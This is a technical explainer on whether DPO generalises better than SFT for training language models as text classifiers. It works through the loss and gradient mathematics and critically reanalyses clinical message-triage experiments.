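# Direct preference optimisation and supervised tuning for classification labels: when penalising rejected answers generalises better

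## How a classification label is used in supervised tuning and in preference training

Text classification means assigning a text to one category from a fixed list, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, or sorting a news story into one of four topics. Developers often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for this task and commonly train them in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs each text with its correct label and raises the probability of that label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds a wrong label and raises the probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one. Researchers disagree about how much the wrong label helps. It might give the model a decision rule that works better on texts unlike the training examples, or it might add little to what the model learns from the correct label.

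In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two models to mark patients' messages to Stanford outpatient clinics as urgent or nonurgent. One physician supplied the correct labels, and the team left out messages that were ambiguous or needed no reply. They trained on 1,300 messages, used 300 to monitor training and pick the best model, and kept 200 for the final test. For example, a patient might write, "The cut from my surgery last week is red and hot, and I had a fever last night," and the physician would label the message urgent.

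### How a generative model gives a label

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token using these probabilities. To turn the model into a classifier, a developer writes a prompt containing an instruction, the permitted labels and the patient's message, and ends it where the answer should begin. The label is the text that comes next. It can be a word such as "urgent" or a code. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) gave each category a capital letter followed by its name. When a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

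Suppose an untrained model gives our message a probability of 0.4 for "urgent" and 0.5 for "nonurgent". The remaining 0.1 goes to other continuations, such as "The" or "I think", so the model may produce something that isn't a label. Yousefiramandi and Cooney prevent this by restricting the output to the permitted labels. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) instead reads the scores of the label tokens directly at the first output step, whatever the model would have written. Because "Yes" and " yes" with a leading space are different tokens, *TabSHAP* (2026) pools the probabilities of all the variants of a label.

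A developer who wants the label probabilities to sum to 1 can divide each one by the total for all permitted labels. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, call the result normalised confidence. For our message, the normalised confidence for urgent is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

Measured accuracy can change a great deal depending on how the label is read from the model. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) scored models on multiple-choice questions in two ways, before any training on the task. Qwen3-8B got 90% of a set of hard school science questions right when they took the most likely answer letter, but 55% when they took the answer whose full text had the highest probability. A much smaller model of the same family got 28% by letter and 32% by full text. Accuracy figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both read the label in the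 same way.

Some researchers replace label tokens with a classification head, a small extra layer that outputs one score per category. They convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one over the categories alone. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) uses this method with GPT-2, an early and very small model, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

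### The supervised loss

Training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce a number called the loss. In SFT, the loss for one example is

SFT loss = −log p(correct label | prompt)

where p is the model's probability and the logarithm is the natural one. With a probability of 0.4 on "urgent", the loss for our message is 0.92. If training lifts that probability to 0.7, the loss drops to 0.36, and at 0.99 it is close to zero. For a label of several tokens, the loss is the sum of the same quantity over the tokens. Yousefiramandi and Cooney count only the label tokens, so that the model gets no credit for predicting the patient's own words. They call the method instruction tuning, a common name for SFT when the input is an instruction.

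The word "nonurgent" appears nowhere in this formula, although the probabilities must still add up to one.

### The preference loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023) designed DPO for chat assistants and summarisers rather than for classification. In those tasks, people can say which of two answers is better, but there is no single correct output. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first trained a separate reward model to predict people's judgements, then trained the language model to score highly on it without drifting too far from where it began. DPO reaches the same goal with one loss function and no separate reward model.

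*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation step by step. Suppose that each answer has a reward, and that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The model that best balances reward against drift from the starting model then has an exact formula, in which the starting model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Solving this formula for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute.

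For classification, the pieces are easiest to define one at a time. The chosen answer carries the correct label and the rejected answer carries a wrong one. The label gap, Δ, is the difference between their log-probabilities:

Δ = log p(chosen | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. The margin, m, is the label gap in the model under training minus the label gap in the reference model:

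m = Δ(trained) − Δ(reference)

The loss for one pair is then

DPO loss = −log σ(β × m)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a paper on models that use software tools, writes the loss in this same form.

If the reference model gives our earlier message a probability of 0.4 for "urgent" and 0.5 for "nonurgent", its label gap is log(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22. At the start of DPO the trained model is identical to the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, including those the model already gets right. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, the label gap becomes 1.25 and the margin 1.48, and with β at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.39. A model that gave 0.35 to "urgent" and 0.10 to "nonurgent" would have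 the same DPO loss, because that loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, but its SFT loss would be 1.05 instead of 0.36.

Practical guides describe β in ways that seem to conflict. OpenAI's developer page *Direct preference optimization* describes a high β as conservative, keeping the model near its previous behaviour, and a low β as aggressive. *DPO Trainer*, the manual for Hugging Face's open-source training library, describes β as the strength of the preference signal, which sounds like the opposite. Both descriptions fit the formula, but at different stages of training. The push on the margin m has size β × (1 − σ(βm)), so a larger β pushes harder at the start, but its push also fades sooner. To bring σ(βm) up to 0.9, training has to multiply the ratio between the two label probabilities by 81 when β is 0.5, and by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. Over a long run, a small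 β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers model training, recommends a starting value of 0.1 for β in its guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and Xie and colleagues used 0.05. Feng and Yang settled on 0.2, but their value isn't directly comparable with the others because the loss in their paper has no reference model and β multiplies the label gap itself.

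### Turning labelled data into preference pairs

A labelled dataset contains no rejected answers, so the developer has to supply them, most easily from the list of labels. In a flipped-label pair, the correct label is the chosen answer and another label from the list is the rejected one. Savage and colleagues built their triage pairs this way, rejecting whichever label the physician had not selected, and Feng and Yang did the same for their question pairs. If there are more than two labels, the developer needs a rule for picking the rejected one. Xie and colleagues drew a wrong label at random.

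In a sampled-mistake pair, the rejected answer is instead a wrong output from the model itself. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to train a safety filter that sorts text into safe, unsafe and borderline. After an initial round of SFT, they generated three outputs for each training example and checked the labels. They set aside examples with three correct outputs. Examples with none went back for more SFT, since there was no correct output to use as the chosen answer. When one or two outputs were correct, they paired correct outputs with incorrect ones, and an example with several different mistakes yielded several pairs.

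Here is how our message might look in each kind of training data:

| Training data | Correct or chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | Urgent | (none) |
| Flipped-label pair | Urgent | Nonurgent |
| Sampled-mistake pair | A hot, red wound with fever after surgery suggests infection. Urgent | The patient describes normal healing and asks for nothing. Nonurgent |

The answers in the last row include a rationale, which is a written explanation before the label. Sampled mistakes don't have to include a rationale, but those used by Liu, Miao and colleagues did. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens, so for such pairs the margin covers the explanation as well as the label, and training changes both. In a flipped-label pair, the answers differ only in the label.

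### The usual order of training

Most developers run SFT first and DPO second. Savage and colleagues trained several SFT models, picked the one that did best on their development messages, and started DPO from it. That model also served as the reference. Hugging Face's library does the same by default, using the model as it stood before DPO unless the user supplies another. OpenAI recommends the same order, saying that a model already tuned on good answers gives DPO a better starting point. Thinking Machines advises at least a light round of SFT first if the model's own outputs don't yet resemble the preference data.

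DPO is usually run after SFT, but the mathematics doesn't require this order. Xie and colleagues started DPO from a general-purpose chat model with no SFT on their labels, and Feng and Yang included one run with DPO alone. The starting point matters when comparing results, because a model that went through SFT and then DPO has also had more training than one that stopped after SFT.

### Two meanings of "generalise"

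Researchers use "generalise" to mean two different things. Feng and Yang write that a larger variety of training examples helps a model generalise, but their evidence is a same-distribution test, which measures accuracy on held-out question pairs from the dataset they trained on. Savage and colleagues also used a same-distribution test, since their 200 test messages came from the same clinics as the training messages and the same physician labelled them.

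Rafailov and colleagues asked how well a model trained with DPO would generalise to inputs outside its training distribution, which is harder than doing well on held-out examples from the same distribution. Transfer is performance on datasets, domains or label definitions that were absent from training. For the triage model, a transfer test might use messages from a children's hospital in another country, or it might keep the Stanford messages and change the rule so that "urgent" means a reply within the hour instead of the same day. A model can do well on the held-out Stanford messages by learning one physician's habits or one clinic's phrasing, which would be of little use in the other hospital. A gain on a same-distribution test is therefore weak evidence of a more robust decision rule.

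### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Plain accuracy, the share of correct labels, can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose that 40 of the 200 test messages are urgent. A model that marks everything nonurgent is right 80% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of messages marked urgent that really are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent messages that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

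F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model marks 50 messages as urgent and 30 of them are, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 for the urgent class is 0.67. The same predictions give an F1 of 0.90 for the nonurgent class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the two F1 scores, which is 0.78 here, compared with 0.44 for the model that marks everything nonurgent.

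None of these scores takes account of the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a triage model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and a clinic can sensibly send the doubtful cases to a nurse. The usual measure of calibration error is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. Xie and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the ten differences. With just two equal groups, one with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy and the other with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE would be 0.075.

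Xie and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might give every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but with confidence always between 98% and 100% when only 80% of its answers are correct.

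## The case for showing the model the wrong answer

Suppose most urgent messages in a clinic's training data mention fever or recent surgery, while most nonurgent ones ask about refills and appointments. A model can reach a low SFT loss by associating "fever" and "surgery" with the label "urgent" and "refill" with "nonurgent". It will then mislabel a message such as "My fever after surgery is gone, can I shower now?", which contains both urgent words but isn't urgent. The case for DPO is that a model which sees both labels for the same message has to learn what makes one right and the other wrong.

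The argument is strongest when the answer is a phrase rather than a single word. SFT raises the probability of the correct phrase, but it can do so by taking probability from thousands of implausible continuations, so a plausible wrong answer may stay almost as likely as before. A preference pair includes that wrong answer in the loss, which falls only if the correct answer becomes more likely relative to it.

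There is some evidence that SFT does little to make tempting wrong answers less likely. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained the open model Mistral 7B on 6,615 school science questions, each followed by the text of its correct answer. Accuracy on held-out test questions rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but the most tempting wrong answers became only slightly less likely. Hamdan and Yuret then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers alone, and scored each option by its log-probability in the first copy minus its log-probability in the second. Accuracy rose to 81%. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one on average. They think the model is unlikely to have learned much new science from a few dozen wrong answers, and infer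 that it already had the knowledge but spread its probability too evenly over plausible options.

The method in this experiment isn't DPO, since it needs two models at test time and can't easily generate text. The answers were also free text, such as "salt water", rather than labels from a short list. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the criticism of SFT than for any particular fix.

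### Why shared wording cancels

A more mechanical argument for DPO concerns wording that the two answers have in common. Suppose that the chosen answer is "This message is urgent" and the rejected one is "This message is nonurgent", and treat each label as one token. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so

log p(chosen) = log p(This message is) + log p(urgent | This message is)

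log p(rejected) = log p(This message is) + log p(nonurgent | This message is)

where every probability is also conditional on the prompt. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the opening words, and the label gap is simply

Δ = log p(urgent | This message is) − log p(nonurgent | This message is)

Suppose the model gives the opening a probability of 0.2, then gives 0.5 to "urgent" and 0.4 to "nonurgent". The SFT loss is 2.30, of which 1.61 comes from the opening and 0.69 from the label, so about 70% of the loss comes from phrasing. The log-probability gap between the labels is 0.22, and it would still be 0.22 if the opening had a probability of 0.9.

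The same cancellation carries over to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each of the model's weights changes, and which determines how training adjusts them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the DPO gradient for one pair in a form equivalent to

gradient of loss = −β × σ(−βm) × [gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected)]

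The factors in front only set the size of the step. Inside the brackets, the opening words contribute the same amount to both terms, so they cancel and leave the effect of each weight on the choice between "urgent" and "nonurgent".

When each label is a single token, the label gap equals the raw score of "urgent" minus the raw score of "nonurgent". A language model computes a raw score for every token and turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the results. That sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, leaving only the two labels' scores. DPO therefore pushes those two scores in opposite directions with equal force and does not directly push any other token's score.

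The gradients cancel only for wording before the point where the two answers diverge. Identical words after the label follow different text in each answer, so the model gives them different probabilities and their gradients no longer match. For a simplified model, Yuan and colleagues show that one step of DPO leaves the shared opening unchanged, raises the probability of the correct label, and lowers the probability of shared words after it. They checked this by training GPT-2 to label tweets as positive or negative, with the true label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. The chosen answer became more likely during training when it was a single word, but less likely when more words followed the label, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". A developer who wants the benefit of the cancellation should therefore end the answer at the label.

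Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TAB-PO* with models that fill in structured records. They agree with the general case for contrast, because after SFT the format is right and many of the remaining errors are between closely related labels. But when they applied plain DPO to records describing clinical communications, the change in main-category F1 ranged from −5.1 to +3.4 points across six models, with four getting worse. The chosen and rejected records were nearly identical, and the team found that part of the training signal was going into brackets and field names instead of the labels.

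The cancellation also matters less once a model has learned the phrasing. If an initial round of SFT has brought the probability of "This message is" close to 1, the opening adds almost nothing to the SFT loss either. The wording shared by the two answers cancels, but the patient's wording can still affect the label gap. If "fever" is more common in urgent messages, a model can attend to that word to widen the gap, just as it can to lower the SFT loss. A flipped label doesn't by itself make this shortcut fail. To do that, the training data needs messages that contain "fever" but are correctly labelled "nonurgent", and those would help under SFT too.

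### The clinical experiments

Savage and colleagues give the most direct evidence for DPO. They tuned the same two models, Meta's Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B, to triage patient messages and to perform several other medical tasks.

In the simplest task, the model had to say whether a passage described a urinary tract infection. A diagnosis required both pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) and symptoms such as pain on urination. GPT-4 wrote 400 cases with symptoms and 400 without, and three physicians corrected them and made them more varied. The team used 300 cases for training, 200 to monitor training, 100 to select the best model and 200 for the final test, though their summary table lists 700 cases in total, not 800. The rejected answer was the other diagnosis, as in their flipped-label pairs for triage.

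For triage, the model decided whether each message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

The clinical reasoning task used 5,161 questions about diagnosis and treatment from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions. Savage and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write its own answer, and used a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer. They trained on 4,095 questions and tested on 410. At least two physicians graded each response, and they agreed 97.2% of the time. The task is a useful comparison because the rejected answers were plausible mistakes, although it isn't strictly classification without a fixed list of labels. The study also covered summaries of clinical notes, where DPO slightly improved ratings.

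For each task the team tried learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, which control how far the weights move at each step, along with their three values of β. They first ran each combination for 1,000 steps, found where the validation error levelled off, and retrained the model for that number of steps. Hugging Face has a public record of one such DPO run on the infection task, *UTI2_L3_1000steps_1e7rate_01beta_CSFTDPO*. Between steps 25 and 1,000, the average log-probability of the chosen answer rose by 3.6 and that of the rejected answer fell by 10.6, so the gap between them widened mostly because the wrong diagnosis became less likely.

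Savage and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare two models on the same test cases. The test uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, and determines whether they favour one model more than chance would explain. Savage and colleagues required a P value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05 because they were testing five tasks and wanted to limit false positives.

| Task | Model | Base | SFT | SFT then DPO | P, DPO against SFT |
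|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |
| Provider triage (F1) | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
| Urgency triage (F1) | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
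| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |

On urinary infections, SFT achieved nearly all the improvement that either method could, and DPO made no significant difference. On provider triage, DPO brought a large gain in both models. On urgency, it raised Llama3's score and slightly lowered Mistral's. DPO also improved clinical reasoning by eight points in one model and seven in the other. It took roughly two to four times as much computing time as SFT. On the infection task, 1,000 steps took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO.

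The gain on exam questions may not carry over to every model. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also used wrong options as rejected answers after SFT. The label gap in its very small medical model grew fivefold, but average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

The study by Savage and colleagues reports Mistral's SFT score for provider triage as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results text. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because after SFT Llama3 scored 0.58 and Mistral did worse than Llama3 on messages for both physicians and medical assistants. If so, DPO improved Mistral's score by 0.14, not 0.08.

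### What changed in triage

F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the study, also reports sensitivity and specificity. For urgency, sensitivity is the recall for urgent messages, and specificity is the recall for nonurgent ones. For provider triage, sensitivity is the recall for messages that need a physician, and specificity is the recall for those that a medical assistant can handle. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity.

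| Decision | Model | Base | SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a physician | Llama3 | 30%, 99% | 34%, 99% | 80%, 84% |
| | Mistral | 20%, 94% | 25%, 95% | 64%, 89% |
| Is urgent | Llama3 | 89%, 70% | 76%, 69% | 63%, 90% |
| | Mistral | 63%, 85% | 64%, 83% | 76%, 78% |

Llama3's F1 for urgency rose from 0.79 to 0.91 with DPO, but the share of urgent messages it caught fell from 76% to 63%. With a sensitivity of 63%, F1 for the urgent class can't be higher than 0.77, so the reported 0.91 must measure something else. All six urgency scores are consistent, to within rounding, with being F1 for the nonurgent class if about 17% of the test messages were urgent. A model that marked every message nonurgent would then score 0.90, almost the same as Llama3 after DPO. Mistral's score fell with DPO even though it caught more of the urgent messages, 76% instead of 64%, so a clinic that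 worries about missed emergencies might well prefer the model with the lower F1.

The average of sensitivity and specificity is a fairer summary because it gives both classes equal weight. DPO scored higher than SFT on this measure in all four comparisons, by about 16 points on provider triage and about 4 on urgency. This supports DPO more strongly than the F1 scores alone, although the untuned Llama3 did better than both tuned versions on urgency.

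Even so, the average can rise without the model getting better at telling the two kinds of message apart. Llama3 rarely chose "physician" before DPO and chose it much more readily afterwards, which raised its sensitivity from 34% to 80% but lowered its specificity from 99% to 84%. Signal detection theory can roughly separate a change in willingness to choose a label from a change in skill. It assumes that the model's scores for the two kinds of message form two bell curves of equal width, and measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations. For Llama3, the distance is 1.9 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO, so its skill seems not to have improved. A developer might have got a similar gain from the SFT model by lowering the probability threshold for choosing "physician". For Mistral, the distance grew from 1.0 to 1.6, which looks like a real improvement. These are rough estimates,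 since a specificity of 99% on a test this small depends on one or two messages.

SFT also had surprisingly little effect on triage, and none of its changes from the base models was significant. Judging by the provider scores, about 70% of the test messages needed a physician. If so, Llama3 after SFT was right on roughly 54% of messages and would have done better by choosing "physician" every time. A model trained on 1,300 labelled examples should at least have learned which label is more common. SFT may have taught the models very little, which would have left DPO more room than usual to improve them. The DPO models had also had more training in total.

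### Explicit and abstract criteria

Savage and colleagues attribute their results to the kind of criterion each task uses. The infection task has an explicit criterion, since a passage qualifies if it mentions both pyuria and urinary symptoms. The triage task has an abstract one, because no list of words determines whether a message can wait until tomorrow. They suggest that SFT strengthens "word-association" reasoning, which is enough when specific words determine the label. DPO also trains on wrong answers, and they think the contrast with right answers lets the model recognise more complex patterns. They therefore recommend SFT alone for tasks with explicit criteria, and SFT followed by DPO for tasks with abstract ones.

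The explanation fits most of the scores, but Savage and colleagues proposed it after seeing them and ran no separate experiment to test it. They didn't measure which words the models relied on, or vary how explicit the rule was while keeping everything else the same. Their two classification tasks also differ in several other ways. GPT-4 wrote the infection cases, while real patients wrote the messages. The infection cases were evenly split between the two answers, and the messages apparently were not. Most importantly, an F1 of 0.98 on the infection test corresponds to about four mistakes in 200 cases, so DPO had almost no room to improve on SFT there, but plenty on triage. The results would look much the same if DPO helped wherever SFT had left many errors, regardless of the kind of rule.

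The distinction between explicit and abstract isn't sharp either. The physician who labelled the messages followed written triage criteria, so the task had rules, even if applying them took judgement.

The infection and exam tests, like the triage one, used test data from the same distribution as the training data, so the scores can't show that DPO made the models rely less on surface words. A more direct test would label one set of messages twice, once by a keyword rule and once by a physician's judgement. If Savage and colleagues are right, DPO should improve on SFT for the physician's labels but not for the keyword labels. The test messages could include some whose keywords suggest the wrong label, like the one about the fever that has gone.

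One task in the 2024 preprint, omitted from the journal article, bears on the hypothesis. Savage and colleagues generated 1,200 descriptions of a patient with low blood sodium, identical except for three laboratory values, and asked the models to pick one of three causes. The causes were equally common, and the laboratory values alone determined the answer. Because the wording never changed, word association could not help, so DPO should have had an advantage if contrast teaches a model to recognise deeper patterns. Llama3 scored an F1 of 0.18 before tuning, 0.18 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO (P = 0.79 for SFT versus DPO). Mistral went from 0.18 to 0.16 with SFT and stayed there with DPO. If these are macro-F1 scores, a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would get 0.17. Although the criterion was explicit, SFT did not teach it to either model, and adding the rejected diagnoses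 made no significant difference.

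## The case that supervised tuning already penalises wrong labels

The argument that SFT needs no rejected label starts from the fact that probabilities sum to one, so making "urgent" more likely lowers the total probability of all other outputs. If training raises "urgent" to 0.95, "nonurgent" can have a probability of at most 0.05.

That limit matters only once "urgent" is very likely. Before then, SFT might lower the probability of odd continuations such as "The" without lowering that of "nonurgent". The gradient of the SFT loss shows which continuations lose probability.

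### Which outputs SFT pushes down

Write z_k for the raw score of token k. The model's probabilities and the SFT loss are then

p(k) = exp(z_k) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j

SFT loss = −log p(correct) = −z_correct + log S

Raising z_k slightly raises log S by p(k) times as much. For the correct label, the term −z_correct also lowers the loss at a rate of 1. The derivatives of the loss are therefore

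for the correct label: p(correct) − 1

for any other token k: p(k)

To lower the loss, training pushes the correct label's score up with a strength of 1 − p(correct) and every other score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the same expressions, and its measurements show both pushes shrinking during training.

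Suppose a model reads an urgent message and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct label, "urgent", 0.5 to "nonurgent" and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. SFT pushes "urgent" up with a strength of 0.6 and "nonurgent" down with a strength of 0.5, while the thousands of other tokens share a downward push of 0.1. SFT therefore already penalises the wrong label, which gets five sixths of the downward push because it is the most likely wrong output.

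This seems to conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that SFT on science questions made tempting wrong answers only slightly less likely. But their answers were phrases. Probability is spread over many possible wordings, so a correct phrase may still have a low probability after training, which leaves plenty of probability for a wrong one. With only two one-word labels to choose from, the correct label can get nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for the wrong one.

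A theoretical comparison also suggests that explicit penalties needn't change the direction of learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified classifier with two classes, each expressed by several tokens. It compares SFT with training that rewards the model for any token from the correct class and gives nothing for the others. For the same model and input, both methods move the average scores of the two classes apart in the same direction. The reward-based step is the SFT step multiplied by the probability the model already gives to the correct class, so if that probability is 0.2, the step is a fifth as large.

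### DPO as logistic regression on two labels

The same kind of calculation shows why DPO with one-token labels pushes only the two labels' scores. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the derivative of the DPO loss for each raw score in the chosen answer and in the rejected one. When both answers are single tokens, they follow the same prompt, so the two sets of scores are the same and their pushes add up:

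on the chosen label: (1 − p(chosen)) + p(chosen) = 1

on the rejected label: −p(rejected) − (1 − p(rejected)) = −1

on any other token k: −p(k) + p(k) = 0

Each of these is multiplied by β × σ(−βm), where m is the margin.

The loss itself also simplifies. Because log S cancels, as *MetaSteer* (2026) also points out, the label gap Δ is z_chosen − z_rejected, and

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−β × (Δ − Δ(reference))))

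This is the loss used in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two classes. It differs only in that β rescales the label gap and the reference model's label gap shifts it.

If β is 1 and the reference model finds both labels equally likely, the DPO loss becomes

−log [p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))]

which is the SFT loss computed over the two labels alone. In a classifier that can output only those two labels, DPO and SFT are then the same method. A generative model can also produce other text, and its SFT loss splits into two parts:

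SFT loss = −log [p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))] − log [p(correct) + p(wrong)]

For the message with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the first part is 0.81, which is the DPO loss under these settings. The second part is 0.11 and penalises text outside the label list, which DPO does not do.

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show that DPO is a form of classification for any β and any reference model. They divide each answer's probability in the trained model by its probability in the reference model, raise the result to the power β, and rescale the two results so that they sum to one. DPO then applies the ordinary classification loss, with a target of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. If β is 0.5 and training moves "urgent" from 0.4 to 0.7 and "nonurgent" from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratios are 1.75 and 0.4. Their square roots are 1.32 and 0.63, so the share for "urgent"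 is 0.68. The negative logarithm of 0.68 is 0.39, which is also the DPO loss for this message.

The two methods are even closer when two labels hold all the probability, as they nearly do after a round of SFT. The wrong label's probability is then 1 − p(correct), so SFT, like DPO, pushes the correct label's score up as strongly as it pushes the wrong label's score down. Because the training signal reaches the rest of the network through these scores, SFT and DPO would change every weight in the same direction for any one message. They would differ only in the size of the change, and so in how much each message counts relative to the others.

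### How quickly the push fades

SFT's push fades quickly as the model learns an example, while DPO's can last much longer. Suppose there are two labels, the correct one starts at a probability of 0.2, and the reference model is the model at that point. The table shows each push as a percentage of its initial strength.

| Probability of correct label | Label gap | SFT | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 |
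|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 63% | 93% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 25% | 86% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.3% | 71% | 0.5% |

When the correct label's probability reaches 0.8, the SFT push has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, a quarter of its initial strength. For DPO with β at 0.1, the margin at that point is 2.77, so the push has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−0.277), or 0.43, which is about 86% of its initial strength. The DPO push falls to 25% only when the log-probability gap between the labels is near 18, where the correct label is about 70 million times as likely as the wrong one.

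DPO's push starts at 0.05, compared with 0.8 for SFT, and exceeds SFT's only when the correct label's probability reaches about 0.96. How quickly the push fades matters more than its initial size, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each method and common optimisers also rescale their steps.

With β at 1, DPO's training signal fades faster than SFT's in this example because the reference model gave the wrong label a higher probability. DPO measures progress from that low starting point, so its signal weakens once the model improves on it, even if the model still favours the wrong label. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this problem premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference model's label gap is −3 and training has brought the gap to −1. The wrong answer is still 2.7 times as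 likely as the correct one, but the weight on the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. They propose treating the reference gap as zero whenever it is negative, which would raise the weight to 0.73. With β at 0.1, the weight without this change would be 0.45, so the problem is mild for the small values that many developers use.

The same offset makes the DPO loss a poor guide to accuracy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss can fall substantially without the model ranking any more pairs correctly. In the example with a reference gap of −3, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 while the model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. The ranking doesn't reverse until the loss reaches 0.05.

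### Where the methods still differ

SFT and DPO differ in how much weight they give examples that the model already gets right. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for one training message and 0.3 for another, SFT gives the second 70 times as much weight. DPO begins with a margin of zero on every pair, so it weights both equally at first, and with a small β the weights stay similar for a long time.

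Extra weight on solved examples could help or hurt. It widens the label gap on messages the model already labels correctly, which might make those decisions less sensitive to changes in wording. It also reduces the relative influence of mislabelled messages, which get the largest updates under SFT because the model gives their labels low probability. But it also uses training updates on messages that need no correction and moves the model towards extreme confidence.

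A developer can change this weighting without any rejected answers. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) shows that, for a wide family of supervised losses, the gradient on the correct token's score is the error, 1 − p(correct), multiplied by a factor that depends on the loss. In standard SFT that factor is always 1. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 before computing the probabilities would make the gradient in supervised training shrink as slowly as it does in DPO with β at 0.1. So if this slow decline is why DPO works better on labels, SFT modified this way should work better too.

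With longer label lists, SFT and DPO also differ in how many wrong labels they penalise, since an ordinary preference pair has just one rejected label. Suppose a model classifying a business story gives 0.3 to "Business", 0.4 to "World", 0.25 to "Technology" and 0.05 to "Sports". SFT lowers the scores of all three wrong labels, "World" the most, while DPO lowers only the score of the rejected label in the pair. If that label is drawn at random and is "Sports", and training raises the score of "Business" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Sports" by 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.42 for "Business" and 0.34 for "World". If the rejected label is "World" instead, the same score changes give 0.48 and 0.23. "World" loses some probability either way, because "Business" gains, but it loses far more when it is the rejected label. Over many examples, random draws cover every wrong label, but they use as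 many pairs on implausible labels as on plausible ones.

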